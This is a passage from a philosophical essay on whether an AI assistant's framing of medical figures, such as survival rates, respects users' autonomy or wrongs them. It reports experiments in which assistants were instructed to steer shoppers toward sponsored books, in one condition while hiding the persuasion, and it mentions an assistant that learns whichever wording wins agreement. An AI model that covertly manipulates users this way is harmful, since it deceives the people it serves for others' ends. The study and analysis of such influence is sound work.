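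An example from Bovens shows how such a test might work. People buying a car often add an expensive radio, though they would never spend that much on the same radio the next day. When this is pointed out to them, they usually try to correct themselves. Some stop buying the radio with the car. Others reason that, since they were happy to buy it with the car, they may as well buy it the next day. Bovens takes this urge to self-correct as a sign that they had been acting on a rule they couldn't identify with.

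In the surgery case, we could tell the patient before the decision is final that 90% survive and 10% die, and that people who hear only the first figure are more likely to accept. The framing passes for that patient if they still want the operation, even in version C, and fails if they now prefer to wait, even in version A. Tarsney's standard also measures people against their considered choices, but here the patient learns about the influence itself and can try to allow for it.

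One weakness is that nobody can tell a particular patient how the framing affected their decision, only that the wording changes some patients' decisions. In version A, nobody has measured even that, so we can describe the test but can't yet carry it out.

A more serious weakness is that people might stand by a choice for different reasons. Ivanković and Engelen observe that if a nudge works just as well after disclosure, either people approve of where it leads or they can't easily resist it even when they know about it. They describe an experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues on advance directives, in which people record the medical care they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Telling people about the default on the form didn't significantly weaken its effect, which is compatible with either explanation.

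### When a shopping assistant admits its bias

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested disclosure with 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or an assistant built on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who chose at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

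The experiment had five conditions. In two, the search engine or the assistant simply listed sponsored books first, and the assistant described every book neutrally. In the other three, the assistant had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the assistant also had instructions to hide its persuasion.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
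| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Assistant, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Assistant, persuading | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Assistant, persuading with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Assistant, persuading but concealing it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Participants who noticed a bias named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their detection score was the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, which accounts for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive assistant reported any bias, but those who did named the right books 80.1% of the time.

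This influence was intended, so we can't infer from the experiment how strongly an accidental slant would affect users. The assistant that only listed sponsored books first is closer to one that consistently orders options in a way nobody planned. Its users chose sponsored books slightly more often than expected by chance, but not significantly more often than search engine users, and hardly any of them could tell which books it favoured.

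In the experiment, the share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 points lower with the disclosure warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The comparison is also a little weaker because the labelled group took part in a second study, run a couple of weeks after the first. Labels may help somewhat, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

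Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the labels but didn't apply them to what the assistant was telling them. Their analysis of the conversations supports this. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant had added caveats about the other books or described them perfunctorily, though these are only associations, since the models chose their own tactics. A label on the sponsored book doesn't reveal that the other books got worse descriptions. An accidental slant that consists mostly of omissions would pose the same problem, because the omitted information isn't on the screen to be labeled. Warnings also failed in Williams-Ceci's writing experiments, which is further evidence that people can know about a bias and still not correct for it.

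The results also count against a simple version of Bovens's claim that these techniques work best when people are unaware of them. Concealment made the assistant less persuasive because it toned down its tactics to avoid being noticed.

### Did the shoppers endorse their books?

Salvi and colleagues let participants keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead. They then explained what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and let participants decide again. The share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. The researchers conclude that the models had produced "genuine conviction".

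Only 30% to 39% of participants had kept their book before the debriefing, so a fall of five points is a larger change than it seems. If 35% had kept it, about one in seven of them changed their minds. The proportion could be higher among people whom the assistant had steered. Of every 100 people who talked to the openly persuasive assistant, 61 chose a sponsored book. If they kept their books at the same rate as everyone else, about 21 still had one when the debriefing began. If all five who changed their minds were among these 21, nearly a quarter of the 21 gave up their book.

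But the share also fell by 3.2 points among users of the assistant that merely listed sponsored books first, even though that assistant had changed very few choices. Some participants probably gave up a book they would have picked anyway because they were annoyed at being tricked.

The choice between a book and a dollar is also a poor test of endorsement, because a participant who realised they would have preferred a different novel might still have wanted this one more than $1. A better test would have let everyone choose again from the whole catalogue after the debriefing. If the share picking sponsored books had then dropped back towards 20%, we would know that few people endorsed what the assistant had led them to choose.

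### A label can be a nudge as well

Disclosure can also change decisions in ways that have little to do with correcting a bias. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues report a field experiment with 152,634 users of a large car-sales site in Asia, where the average car cost about $62,000. Some users saw no review summary. The others saw a summary of either strengths and weaknesses or strengths alone, labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human editor, or with no source given.

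When the summary listed both strengths and weaknesses, adding the AI label raised the rate of dealer appointments from 2.5% to 3.0%, but purchases fell from 70 to 38, compared with 97 under the human label. Choi and colleagues suggest that people assume AI has processed a great many reviews. This would make a car's strengths seem worth a visit to the dealer and its weaknesses more alarming when it is time to pay.

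These are small numbers for groups of about 22,000 people, and the true fall in purchases could be anywhere from about a fifth to two thirds. When summaries listed only strengths, by contrast, the AI label slightly lowered the rate of appointments and purchases barely changed, with 87 with the label and 85 without. Choi and colleagues describe this as a boost to purchases, but a difference of two sales is too small to be evidence of one.

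Buyers could learn from the AI label who had written the summary, but not whether it was slanted. A label is also part of the choice architecture, so we can't assume that adding one restores the decision people would have made without any influence. In the surgery case, a notice that an AI wrote the answer might make "90% of patients survive" more or less persuasive, but the patient would still learn nothing about the framing.

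### Endorsement or an influence that lasted?

People who stand by a choice after disclosure may endorse it, or the influence may still be working. Bovens offers one way to tell the difference. He imagines the fox in Aesop's fable, who has lost his appetite for the grapes he can't reach and sincerely says he no longer wants them. If someone lowered the vine and the fox was soon eating grapes again, we would doubt that his preferences had really changed. Likewise, Bovens is reluctant to say that a person genuinely prefers what a nudge led them to choose if they would choose differently without it.

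Bovens also allows that a nudged preference can become genuine. Someone may get used to healthy food, or come to see themselves as a healthy eater, until they choose the salad even where nobody has rearranged the menu. A lasting effect then counts in favour of the choice, provided it fits with what the person wants in general. But this takes repetition, and most patients decide about a particular operation only once. They should therefore be asked whether the decision suits them before they commit to anything. Once they have told their family and booked time off work, they have other reasons to stick with it, and after the operation they cannot reverse it.

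Asking people who all saw the same wording still won't tell us whether their answers reflect endorsement or the wording's lasting influence. We need people who first saw different wordings, like the two groups in the lung cancer experiment, of whom 18% and 44% preferred radiation. Suppose researchers then showed everyone both sets of figures, explained how the wording had shifted people's choices and asked them to choose again. If around 30% of each group then chose radiation, the disclosure would have removed the effect, and we could reasonably treat the new choices as the patients' own. But if 20% of one group and 42% of the other chose it, nearly everyone could have stood by their first choice while the wording still determined what 22 in every 100 people chose.

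Even a gap that lasts is open to interpretation. A patient who thinks surgery and radiation are about equally good has no reason to switch after learning about the framing, and might honestly endorse either one.

The test should give clearer results for unintended framings than it did for the shopping assistant. Salvi's participants learned that someone had been trying to trick them, which gave them a reason to change their minds even about a good book. In version A, patients have no trick to resent, so those who change their minds after seeing both figures are more likely to be responding to the figures.

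## What would it take for a framing to respect the user's autonomy?

Showing users how a framing influenced them and letting them choose again takes time, and few people would put up with it for every question. It would be better if the first answer respected the user's autonomy, the capacity to decide by one's own values and reasoning. Philosophers who write about nudges disagree about what that takes, and their standards lead to different conclusions about the surgery case.

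### Who controls the evaluation?

In a 2010 essay that *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes at length, Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch define autonomy as the extent to which people control their own evaluations and deliberation. They argue that pushing people towards an option by means other than rational persuasion reduces that control, even if every option stays open. They imagine a government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice, and think this may threaten liberty more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. A driver who resents the law still decides to obey it, but the viewer has lost some control over the decision. In a passage that Gingerich (2015) quotes, they say that attempts to undermine this control are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as open coercion.

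The survival wording reduces a patient's control equally in version A, where nobody foresaw its influence, and version C, where the designer tuned that influence, because the patient reads the same sentence in both. Hausman and Welch still see an important difference, because a person who calculates how to shape someone's choice imposes their own will. They also think an action is no less the agent's own if similar weaknesses in judgment would have affected it anyway, as they might have if the patient had asked the surgeon instead.

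Their worry is therefore both that patients lose some control and that somebody else gains it. In version A, patients lose control and nobody gains it. In version B, the designer has measured the tilt and could take control at any time by switching wordings, but isn't trying to get patients to do anything.

In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch offers a reason why intention might matter to autonomy itself. He separates sovereignty, which is having the final say over what you do, from non-alienation, which is living in line with your deep commitments. Suppose a man keeps kosher but weakens at the sight of bacon. To help him, the owner of his cafeteria moves the bacon away from eye level, and he chooses something else. He has sovereignty, because he could still have taken the bacon, and non-alienation, because his lunch fits his commitments. Enoch still thinks something is missing, and compares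 the man to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke. On his view, a choice is fully autonomous only if it fits your commitments *because* you were in control.

The "because" marks an explanation, and a good explanation mentions whatever stands out. If the owner moved the bacon on purpose, an explanation of the man's lunch should mention that. If the bacon was there for no particular reason, its position influences him just as much but usually doesn't stand out, so his autonomy suffers less. Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree and thinks a nudge with a larger effect reduces it more.

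On this account, a patient who values extra years of life and accepts surgery may have made the decision that suits her, but we still have to ask how much her own control explains it. In version C, the tuning is part of the explanation. In version A it probably isn't, at least for one patient. But the relevant explanation depends on what we ask. Her wish to see her grandchildren grow up may be enough to explain why this patient accepted, but we have to mention the wording to explain why more patients across a country accepted surgery after they began consulting the assistant. Enoch allows for "structural nudges", which belong to a social arrangement rather than to anyone's intentions, and one habit repeated to millions of patients is a plausible example.

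### Could the user easily resist it?

Saghai (2013) argues in *Salvaging the concept of nudge* that an influence preserves freedom of choice if it leaves people's options alone and they could easily resist it. People can easily resist an influence when they can become aware of the pressure, can stop themselves from going along with it, and aren't in circumstances that seriously weaken either ability. Saghai's example of an influence that people could resist, but not easily, is a drug advertisement in which a monotonous voice lists the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people.

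Users seem able to resist the survival wording just by asking how many patients die, but Saghai lists stress, anxiety, fatigue, time pressure and submission to perceived authority among the things that weaken resistance. Someone who asks about an operation late at night may be subject to all of them. *Nudgeability*, a review of what makes people susceptible to nudges, reports that several systematic reviews and meta-analyses found fairly modest effects. This offers some reassurance because it suggests that many people resist nudges or never feel them. However, an average doesn't show which people these are, and the lung cancer wording moved 26 in every 100 people.

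The test also leaves out undecided patients, who need it most. To resist easily is to avoid, without effort, doing something you *don't want* to do. A patient with no view yet about surgery has no such preference to act on, and Saghai accepts that the criterion doesn't apply to such people. In a reply to critics, Saghai (2013) reworded the condition so that the person must be able to easily resist the attempt to influence them, but it is still unclear what an undecided patient would be resisting.

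Saghai counts only intentional influences as nudges and calls unintentional ones morally and politically irrelevant, which would rule out versions A and B. But the three conditions describe the patient's abilities and situation, not the designer's aims, so we can apply them to any version. Saghai also thinks some health choices, such as certain reproductive and end-of-life choices, matter so much to a self-determining life that making an influence easy to resist may not protect them enough. Deciding whether to have an operation that kills one patient in ten seems similar.

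### Framing as advice

Most of these writers assume that nudges bypass people's reasoning, but Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that many nudges give people reasons. A surgeon who says "90% survive" usually thinks the operation is worth having, and it is sensible for a patient to treat an expert's choice of words as an implicit recommendation.

Levy applies the same idea to an experiment with lung specialists. When the researchers described a patient, 54% of the specialists said they would order a scan. When the researchers added that somebody had already ordered one, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers put the difference down to bias. Levy replies that another doctor's decision to order a scan is evidence that the patient needs one.

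Levy thinks that people who nudge others by giving them bad reasons subvert autonomy much as liars do. For example, some voters favour the candidate at the top of the ballot, perhaps because they take first place for a recommendation. Treating first place that way is often a good rule, but it misleads voters when officials list candidates alphabetically or in random order.

Version A resembles the ballot paper because patients take the survival wording as advice, though nobody gave any. The wording could still carry some information if medical writers use it more often for operations that are worth having and the model has learned this pattern. Researchers could check whether the assistant uses it more often for good operations than for poor ones. If it uses the wording equally often for both, patients who take it as a recommendation are relying on a cue that is unrelated to whether the operation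 is worth having.

Levy's account may therefore rate version C above version A. A kind designer with good evidence that most patients need the operation is giving them a real recommendation, while a hospital chain that wants to sell operations is giving them a dishonest one. This is surprising, but a well-informed adviser's hint is more useful to a patient than an accident of wording. However, the patient can't question a hint. If the assistant openly recommended surgery and explained why, the patient would get the same evidence and could also ask what it rested on.

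### What would the user judge better?

Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) considers whether this should mean the judgements people actually make, which may be uninformed or biased, or those they would make with all the relevant information and no bias. The economist Robert Sugden objects to both readings, though Sunstein disagrees with him. He argues that the standard covers only a narrow range of cases if it is about self-control problems, and is plainly paternalistic if it is about the "latent preferences" people would have under better conditions.

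A patient who has decided to have the operation but keeps putting off the phone call has a self-control problem. If the survival wording gets her to ring the hospital, it helps her by her own actual judgement, whatever the designer intended. Most users in the surgery case don't yet know what they want, so the standard would have to be their informed preference, and they may not have one. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) makes this objection to Thaler and Sunstein, whose standard relies on "purified" preferences. Behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options, so there may be no underlying preference to find by removing biases. An assistant might then have to help patients form a preference, which gives its wording more influence than if it were only helping them express one.

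### Buss's doubt about autonomy

Sarah Buss argues in a 2005 paper, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that our duty not to manipulate each other has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". She claims that manipulators don't take away people's ability to choose, and usually depend on it. She also argues that an autonomous person wouldn't rationally reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her most notable example is romantic love, which people often, and perhaps necessarily, cultivate with behaviour we could fairly call manipulative. *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (Sunstein, 2015) defends nudges on grounds similar to Buss's claim about the ability to choose, arguing that people keep their full agency as long as they keep their freedom of choice.

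One reply is that autonomy takes more than the ability to choose. A patient with false beliefs about an operation still has her own values and can still reason, but she is less able to get what she wants. This reply is a stronger objection to lies than to the survival wording, which leaves her with only true beliefs. To object to that wording, we would have to add that it distorts how much weight she gives to the risk of dying, and it is hard to say what the right weight is.

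In reply to Buss's second claim, the encyclopedia argues that manipulation an autonomous person would consent to isn't wrongful. This is useful for a designer because what people would consent to depends on when they ask. A patient who has chosen surgery and lies awake the night before may want to hear that 90% of patients survive. A month earlier, while still deciding, the same patient had good reason to want both figures.

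### Both rates, in random order

The obvious remedy is to give both the survival rate and the death rate, although one still has to come first. Giving both resembles the measures that Hausman and Welch find least troubling, such as cooling-off periods, which counteract a weakness in people's deliberation without pushing them towards either option.

Suppose an assistant always gives both the survival rate and the death rate for a surgery, and only the order varies. In this invented example, 75% of users accept surgery when the survival rate comes first and 55% when the death rate does. The simplest explanation is that, of every 100 users, 55 would accept and 25 would decline in either order, while 20 would accept only if the survival rate came first. If the assistant chooses the order at random, about 10 of those 20 see the survival rate first and accept, so about 65% of users accept overall.

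The assistant no longer favours one order, but an effectively random order still decides the answer for 20 users in 100. The true number could be higher. If 5 users reacted against the figure they saw first, 25 would have to go along with it to produce the same percentages, and the order would decide the answer for 30.

The 65% figure is only the midpoint between two framed results, not the rate at which people "really" want surgery. Suppose all 20 would decline if they had a month to think. Putting survival first then misleads all 20, putting deaths first misleads none, and random order misleads 10. If all 20 would accept after a month, putting survival first misleads none, putting deaths first misleads all 20, and random order still misleads 10. Randomising is a hedge for a designer who doesn't know which order serves users better.

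The standards disagree about the result:

| Standard | Both rates in random order |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody else controls the choice (Hausman and Welch) | Meets it, because no one picks the order to get a result |
| Users control their own evaluation (Hausman and Welch) | Fails for the 20 |
| The user's control explains the good choice (Enoch) | Falls short for the 20, though less than if someone had picked the order to steer them |
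| Users could easily resist (Saghai) | Unclear, because many of the 20 may have had no preference to defend |
| The framing gives good reasons (Levy) | Fails if users take the first rate as advice |
| Users' own informed judgement (Sunstein) | Fails for about 10 of the 20, if they have a settled informed preference |

On Buss's view, everyone in the example made a choice and nobody's autonomy suffered. That seems too generous for the 20, although none of them lost the ability to decide otherwise.

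Random order is also useful as a permanent split test. If the designer can find out what users decide, they can compare decisions under the two orders to see how many users the order still sways, then try to reduce that number by changing the rest of the answer.

### Counts and comparisons

Natural frequencies are counts of people from one group, such as "10 of every 100 patients die". In the lung cancer figures, 34 of 100 surgery patients were alive after five years, compared with 22 of 100 radiation patients. A writer could truthfully say that surgery leads to 55% more survivors, 15% fewer deaths, or 12 more survivors in every 100 patients. A reader who has the counts can work out all three statements and needn't rely on the one the writer preferred.

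Counts can still frame the choice, as they did in the lung cancer experiment. An assistant can do a little better by putting both outcomes in one sentence, such as "Of 100 patients, 90 survive the operation and 10 die." This gives the same information as the two-rate answer but makes it obvious that both figures describe the same 100 people.

A complete answer can get long. The lung cancer table contains twelve numbers just to show survival under two treatments at three points in time. If each treatment also had five possible complications, giving each risk in both forms would add another twenty. A tired patient given 32 numbers may fall back on the first or most frightening one, and mental overload is another of the conditions that Saghai says weaken resistance. It makes more sense to give both forms for the one or two figures that could change the decision, and to offer to provide the rest.

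### Asking first, and recommending openly

An assistant has to know what the user cares about to know which figures could change the decision. Of two patients with the same cancer, one might want above all to be at a daughter's wedding next year, while the other might want the best chance of being alive in five years. After one year, 77 of 100 radiation patients are alive, compared with 68 of 100 surgery patients, so the first patient has reason to choose radiation. The five-year figures favour surgery, so the second has reason to choose that instead. An assistant that opened with "90% of patients survive the operation" would have given neither patient the figure they needed.

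Asking first also helps with the gap in Saghai's test, because a patient who has just said what matters most can more easily notice when an answer steers them away from it. On Enoch's account, the patient's own commitments then explain more of the decision.

The wording of the question also frames the decision. "What worries you most?" turns attention to what could go wrong, while "What are you hoping for?" turns it to what could go right. In the restaurant example from Banchio and colleagues, an innocent question led the user away from the best option. An open question, such as "What matters to you in this decision?", probably leads the user less, but it is harder to answer for people who have never thought about what matters to them.

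Some users don't want to weigh figures and ask the assistant what they should do. If it refuses to say, they will probably look for a recommendation in its wording, as Levy's account predicts, so refusing doesn't make it neutral. It could respect them more by recommending openly and saying what the advice depends on. For example, it could recommend radiation if the next year matters most and surgery if the next five years do. The user can then disagree with the reason. This works only if the stated reason is what produced the advice, which a user can't check.

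### Teaching users to spot the frame

An assistant could also teach people to deal with frames on their own. In a short lesson on survival rates, people would learn to subtract the figure from 100, then ask what period it covers and how it compares with doing nothing. Psychologists call this kind of help boosting, because it improves people's decision-making instead of exploiting its weaknesses. Enoch thinks boosting, done well, can leave autonomy fully intact.

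Framing a choice in a way that respects the user's autonomy is harder than it sounds. When the assistant in BIT's experiment warned users about an "anchor", the warning itself nudged them towards the cheaper subscription, and they showed no clear benefit once the assistant was gone.

The opposite danger is that people lose skills they already have. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hazards of Putting Ethics on Autopilot*, Friedland and colleagues argue that steady nudging may make employees less willing and able to reflect on the ethics of their decisions. They think AI assistants could make this worse, because people tend to favour the technology's suggestions over their own judgement and companies can customise assistants to steer staff more precisely. A nudge can also displace the goal it was meant to serve. Staff whose assistant keeps prompting them to maintain five-star ratings may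 start working for the rating instead of the customer. Friedland and colleagues recommend "ethical boosting", which prompts people to reflect instead of react.

They are concerned with influence that employers design, and their five-star example includes bonus points and financial rewards, which Thaler and Sunstein would usually call incentives rather than nudges. The argument also depends on repetition. Most people decide about a particular operation only once, so they never form a habit that they could lose. But if an assistant has handled every landlord, laptop and insurance policy for years, they could lose the general habit of asking how a figure would look the other way round. That would matter especially for unplanned framings, since a user who asks awkward questions may be the only person able to catch one. BIT's single session was far too short to detect such a loss.

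### Assistants that nudge people to be better

Philosophers who want AI assistants to help people make better moral judgements disagree about whether those assistants may nudge. An assistant might remind its user of a promise, or suggest waiting an hour before sending an angry message. Critics worry that such nudges would lead people to act well without reflection, and perhaps by moral standards that aren't their own. Defenders answer that some nudges prompt reflection. A pause before sending the message, for example, leaves the user to decide whether the anger is justified.

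Levy (2017), in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, defends a similar category, "nudges to reason", which change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. One example is choosing a messenger whom the audience won't reject out of hand. Levy expects critics to object that evidence has the same weight whoever delivers it, so choosing the messenger still works on non-rational parts of the mind. The objection has some force, but people who dismiss good evidence because of who delivered it arguably aren't reasoning well to begin with.

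Sunstein's standard is harder to apply to nudges meant to improve people morally, because these nudges change the judgement that is supposed to approve of them. An assistant might lead one person to give up meat and another to stop worrying about eating it. Both might be glad afterwards, so we can't use their approval to determine which of them the assistant treated with respect.

Nudging people only to reflect avoids much of this difficulty, but it can still favour one option. An assistant that suggests sleeping on the decision whenever a user leans towards surgery, but never when the user leans against it, could reduce the number of operations without citing any figures.

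## Does unintended influence wrong the user?

A wording can reduce a patient's control over a decision without anyone having treated the patient badly. Someone *wrongs* the patient only if they breach a duty they owe to that patient, which gives the patient a complaint against them in particular. Most people would accept such a complaint in version C of the surgery case, where the designer tuned the wording to get more operations. A complaint is less obviously justified in version A, where nobody foresaw the tilt, or in version B, where the designer measured it and left it alone.

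### Harm, wrongful conduct, wronging, blame and repair

Arguments about unintended influence often run together five ideas, each of which can occur without some of the others:

| Idea | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Someone ends up worse off than they would have been | A patient dies in an operation that a careful surgeon had good reason to recommend. The surgeon wronged nobody. |
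| Wrongful conduct | Someone does what they ought not to do | A drunk driver gets home along an empty road. No particular person has a complaint. |
| Wronging | Someone breaches a duty to a particular person | A colleague reads your diary and puts it back. You may be no worse off. |
| Blame | Someone deserves criticism | A man visits his sick aunt only because he hopes to inherit. The visit itself is fine. |
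| Duty to repair | Someone has to put things right | A hiker breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. Breaking in was justified, but the hiker owes the owner a new window. |

Harm is the easiest of these to mistake for wronging. A patient swayed by version C's wording may live ten years longer because of the operation and still object to what the hospital chain did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. People still argue about whether a nudge is manipulative after agreeing that it helps, which would make no sense if only harm mattered. Harm does make a manipulative act worse, according to the encyclopedia.

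Whether someone is to blame is also a separate question from whether they wronged anyone. The encyclopedia suggests that we may blame children less for manipulative behaviour without denying that they behave manipulatively. A company that says "we never meant to influence anyone" may likewise have a good defence against blame, but it may still have failed its users.

### If nobody has a purpose, is there a wrong?

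The best argument that versions A and B wrong nobody starts from what makes manipulation wrong. In a 2025 paper that the encyclopedia quotes, Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit their target's agency, the capacity to act for reasons. Iago, for example, needs Othello to reason, because his plan depends on the conclusions Othello will draw. Renzo thinks this is a special way of using a person as a means. It also covers a manipulator who wants only what the target wants, since "I am still imposing my end on you" even if my end is your success. Version C therefore wrongs the user whether the designer is greedy or kind.

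We can turn this account into an argument about the other versions:

1. An influence on someone's decision wrongs them only if it makes their agency serve an end that somebody else has imposed.
2. Nobody can impose an end that nobody has.
3. In versions A and B, nobody has the end of getting users to accept surgery.
4. Therefore, the influence in versions A and B does not wrong the user.

Some cases in Renzo's *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (2021) seem to support it. Al gives Bianca overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb, and Bianca decides that she must kill Clint to save many lives. Clint is innocent. In one case Al knows this and dislikes Clint. In another, Al has investigated carefully and sincerely believes that Clint has a bomb. Bianca has the same evidence and reasons the same way in both cases, but Renzo holds that Al wrongs her only when he deceives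 her. In that case, if Clint can defend himself by harming either of them, he should harm Al, because Al owes it to Bianca to bear the harm that results from misleading her.

Patients in versions A and C also have the same evidence, but only those in version C seem able to say that someone used them.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) says manipulation is wrong because it insults people's dignity and because it replaces their choices with those of outsiders, who probably know less about their lives. Both explanations seem at first to fit this argument, but no outsider makes a choice in version A. The worry about lack of knowledge still applies there, and with more force, because a habit copied from medical writing contains no information about this patient, whereas a kind designer has at least some view about what patients need.

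Premise 3 is doubtful for an assistant in version A that has learned to use whichever wording gets each user to agree, because its behaviour has something like a goal. Whether pursuing that goal could wrong anyone depends on whether an assistant can owe duties. A user might reasonably doubt that it can, while thinking that the company has many duties to them.

The weakest step is premise 1. Renzo explains one way of wronging people and doesn't claim that there are no others. He also stipulates that the honest Al was not negligent, so we can't draw conclusions from that case about an Al who didn't bother to check. Another of his cases is closer to negligence. Al tells Bianca, as a joke she will understand, that Clint is about to set off a bomb. Esther overhears, takes it seriously and attacks Clint. Al didn't aim to mislead Esther, but he was reckless to joke where she could hear. Renzo is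 "somewhat inclined" to accept a broader principle under which Al would have to bear the costs here too, though he says that defending it would take further work.

Version B is like the joke, if the person telling it had already seen people take it seriously. But Esther ends up with a false belief, while the patient has only true ones, so Renzo's broader principle would apply only if the wording makes surgery seem better for that patient than it is. The wording might do this for some patients and correct an excessive fear in others.

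### The careless passenger

Another argument that unintended influence doesn't wrong users is that it is inevitable. An assistant has to use some wording, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so users can't complain that a wording influenced them.

The encyclopedia's story of Jones, who shoved a rival off a crowded train, addresses version C, because the shove was not one of the unavoidable bumps. It doesn't settle versions A and B. A closer comparison for those is a passenger who turns round without looking and knocks someone over with a large rucksack. The passenger didn't mean to, and some bumping was unavoidable on that train too, but they could have taken the rucksack off. The designer in version A is like a passenger who has never noticed how far the rucksack sticks out, while the designer in version B is like one who has felt it hit people at every stop and kept it on.

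The inevitability argument is invalid because the fact that some wording is unavoidable doesn't make this particular wording unavoidable. It does protect designers from complaints about influence that no available wording would remove. In the invented example of an assistant that gives both rates, their order still decided the answer for 20 users in 100. Suppose that 80 in 100 would accept surgery after reading only the survival rate, and 50 in 100 after reading only the death rate. A single rate would then sway 30 users in 100, and giving both would spare 10 of them. If the designer gave only one rate, those 10 could object that the influence on them was avoidable, but the other 20 couldn't unless someone found an even better answer.

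### Carelessness as a wrong

Negligence is failing to take the care we owe to people our conduct may affect. A pharmacist who assures a customer that two medicines are safe together, without looking it up, is not using the customer's decision to serve an end. The customer can still complain that the pharmacist owed it to them to check, a complaint that a passer-by who never asked could not make. This is a counterexample to premise 1, since the pharmacist wronged the customer by influencing their decision without imposing any end on them.

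The pharmacist's assurance may be false, whereas "90% of patients survive" is true. But a true statement can still be careless, such as telling a visibly pregnant customer that "most people can take these together."

Harmless cases are a more serious difficulty, because we usually want people to be careful so that nobody gets hurt. If surgery and radiation are about equally good for a patient, wording that sways them towards surgery leaves them no worse off. But carelessness may wrong people even when it leaves them no worse off. An official who carelessly loses your postal vote has wronged you even if your candidate wins by thousands, because you were entitled to take part and the official was responsible for your ballot. If patients have a similar claim to decide on a fair presentation of the facts, careless wording can wrong them whatever they decide. The comparison isn't perfect, since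 a lost vote isn't counted, while a patient swayed by a frame still makes the decision.

How much care a designer owes depends on what is at stake, how foreseeable the influence is and how hard it would be to prevent, so the cases under version A differ. The lung cancer experiment made the effect of presenting survival rates foreseeable, and a wrong decision about surgery could be fatal. A company that offers an assistant for medical questions and never looks into this effect has been careless towards the people who ask them. By contrast, nobody could easily have predicted that the assistant in BIT's experiment would make a worthless magazine offer more effective, so before the test that influence was closer to an accident.

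Version B's designer knew of the risk, so their blame depends on whether a better wording was reasonably available. Leaving the assistant unchanged was not careless if every alternative would have influenced patients just as much. But if one more sentence would have removed a third of the effect, as in the invented example, leaving it unchanged was worse than careless, because the designer knowingly exposed users to the risk.

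It is also unclear who has a complaint. The wording sways only some patients, and nobody can identify them, since a patient who accepted surgery might have accepted it anyway. Suppose a bus company skips its brake checks and one bus crashes. Some philosophers would say the company wronged every passenger it exposed to the risk, while others would say it wronged only those who were hurt. On the first view, everyone who asked the assistant about surgery and got the careless wording has a complaint. On the second, only the patients swayed by the wording do, and the assistant's developer could correct it but wouldn't know whom to compensate.

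### What an adviser agrees to

In *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003), Patricia Greenspan locates the problem in the relationship between two people. She argues that manipulators set up "unfair terms of social exchange", which she compares to price-fixing. They take more than their fair share of power over how someone else sees the options. What counts as a fair share varies. We let a teacher hide the dull parts of a subject from beginners, and we let a friend who is cheering us up dwell on the bright side. But someone who hands over power for one purpose can complain if the other person uses it for something else. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens safely, and the crew would have betrayed him if they had used the occasion to mutiny.

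A person who asks an assistant about an operation gives it a good deal of power to decide what to mention and how to put it, on the understanding that the answer is meant to inform them. The designer in version C exploits that understanding. In version B, the designer knows that the answer steers patients, but the patients don't. Greenspan's example shows why this matters. A boss presents every unpleasant task as a favour by comparing it with worse ones, and expects the staff to play along. Even employees who see through this find it hard to object, because the boss has kept the real terms out of discussion. Patients in version B are in a weaker position because they don't know there is anything to discuss.

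Greenspan's account is harder to apply to version A. She allows that people can manipulate unconsciously, for instance by approving of women mainly when they take supportive roles. She also describes faculty meetings in which everyone is expected to announce their vote before the secret ballot. Perhaps nobody is orchestrating the pressure, but the habit compromises people's autonomy by making dissent harder. Repeating one fixed phrase to every patient is a similar habit. On the other hand, Greenspan says that ordinary influences on choice undermine autonomy when a manipulator *decides* to capitalise on them, and nobody in version A has decided to do that.

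Her emphasis on trust suggests a way to settle it. The terms of a relationship depend on what people could reasonably expect when they entered it. If a company presents its assistant as a source of health advice, users can reasonably expect the company to have checked for well-known ways of misleading patients. A company that hasn't checked breaks those terms, even if it didn't intend to influence anyone. If the same model powers a game in which users chat with a pirate, a player who asks the pirate about surgery can expect much less. The strength of a patient's complaint therefore depends partly on how the company presented the assistant, and general-purpose assistants are hard to place between these two cases.

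### Does the framing infringe a right?

On Sophie Gibert's Reductive View, manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right the person has against interference by other people. A summary in Soziopolis, a German social science site, explains that these rights are "not themselves rights against being prevented from acting autonomously". If Gibert is right, we can ask which right, if any, the wording of version A or B infringes without first deciding whether either version is manipulation.

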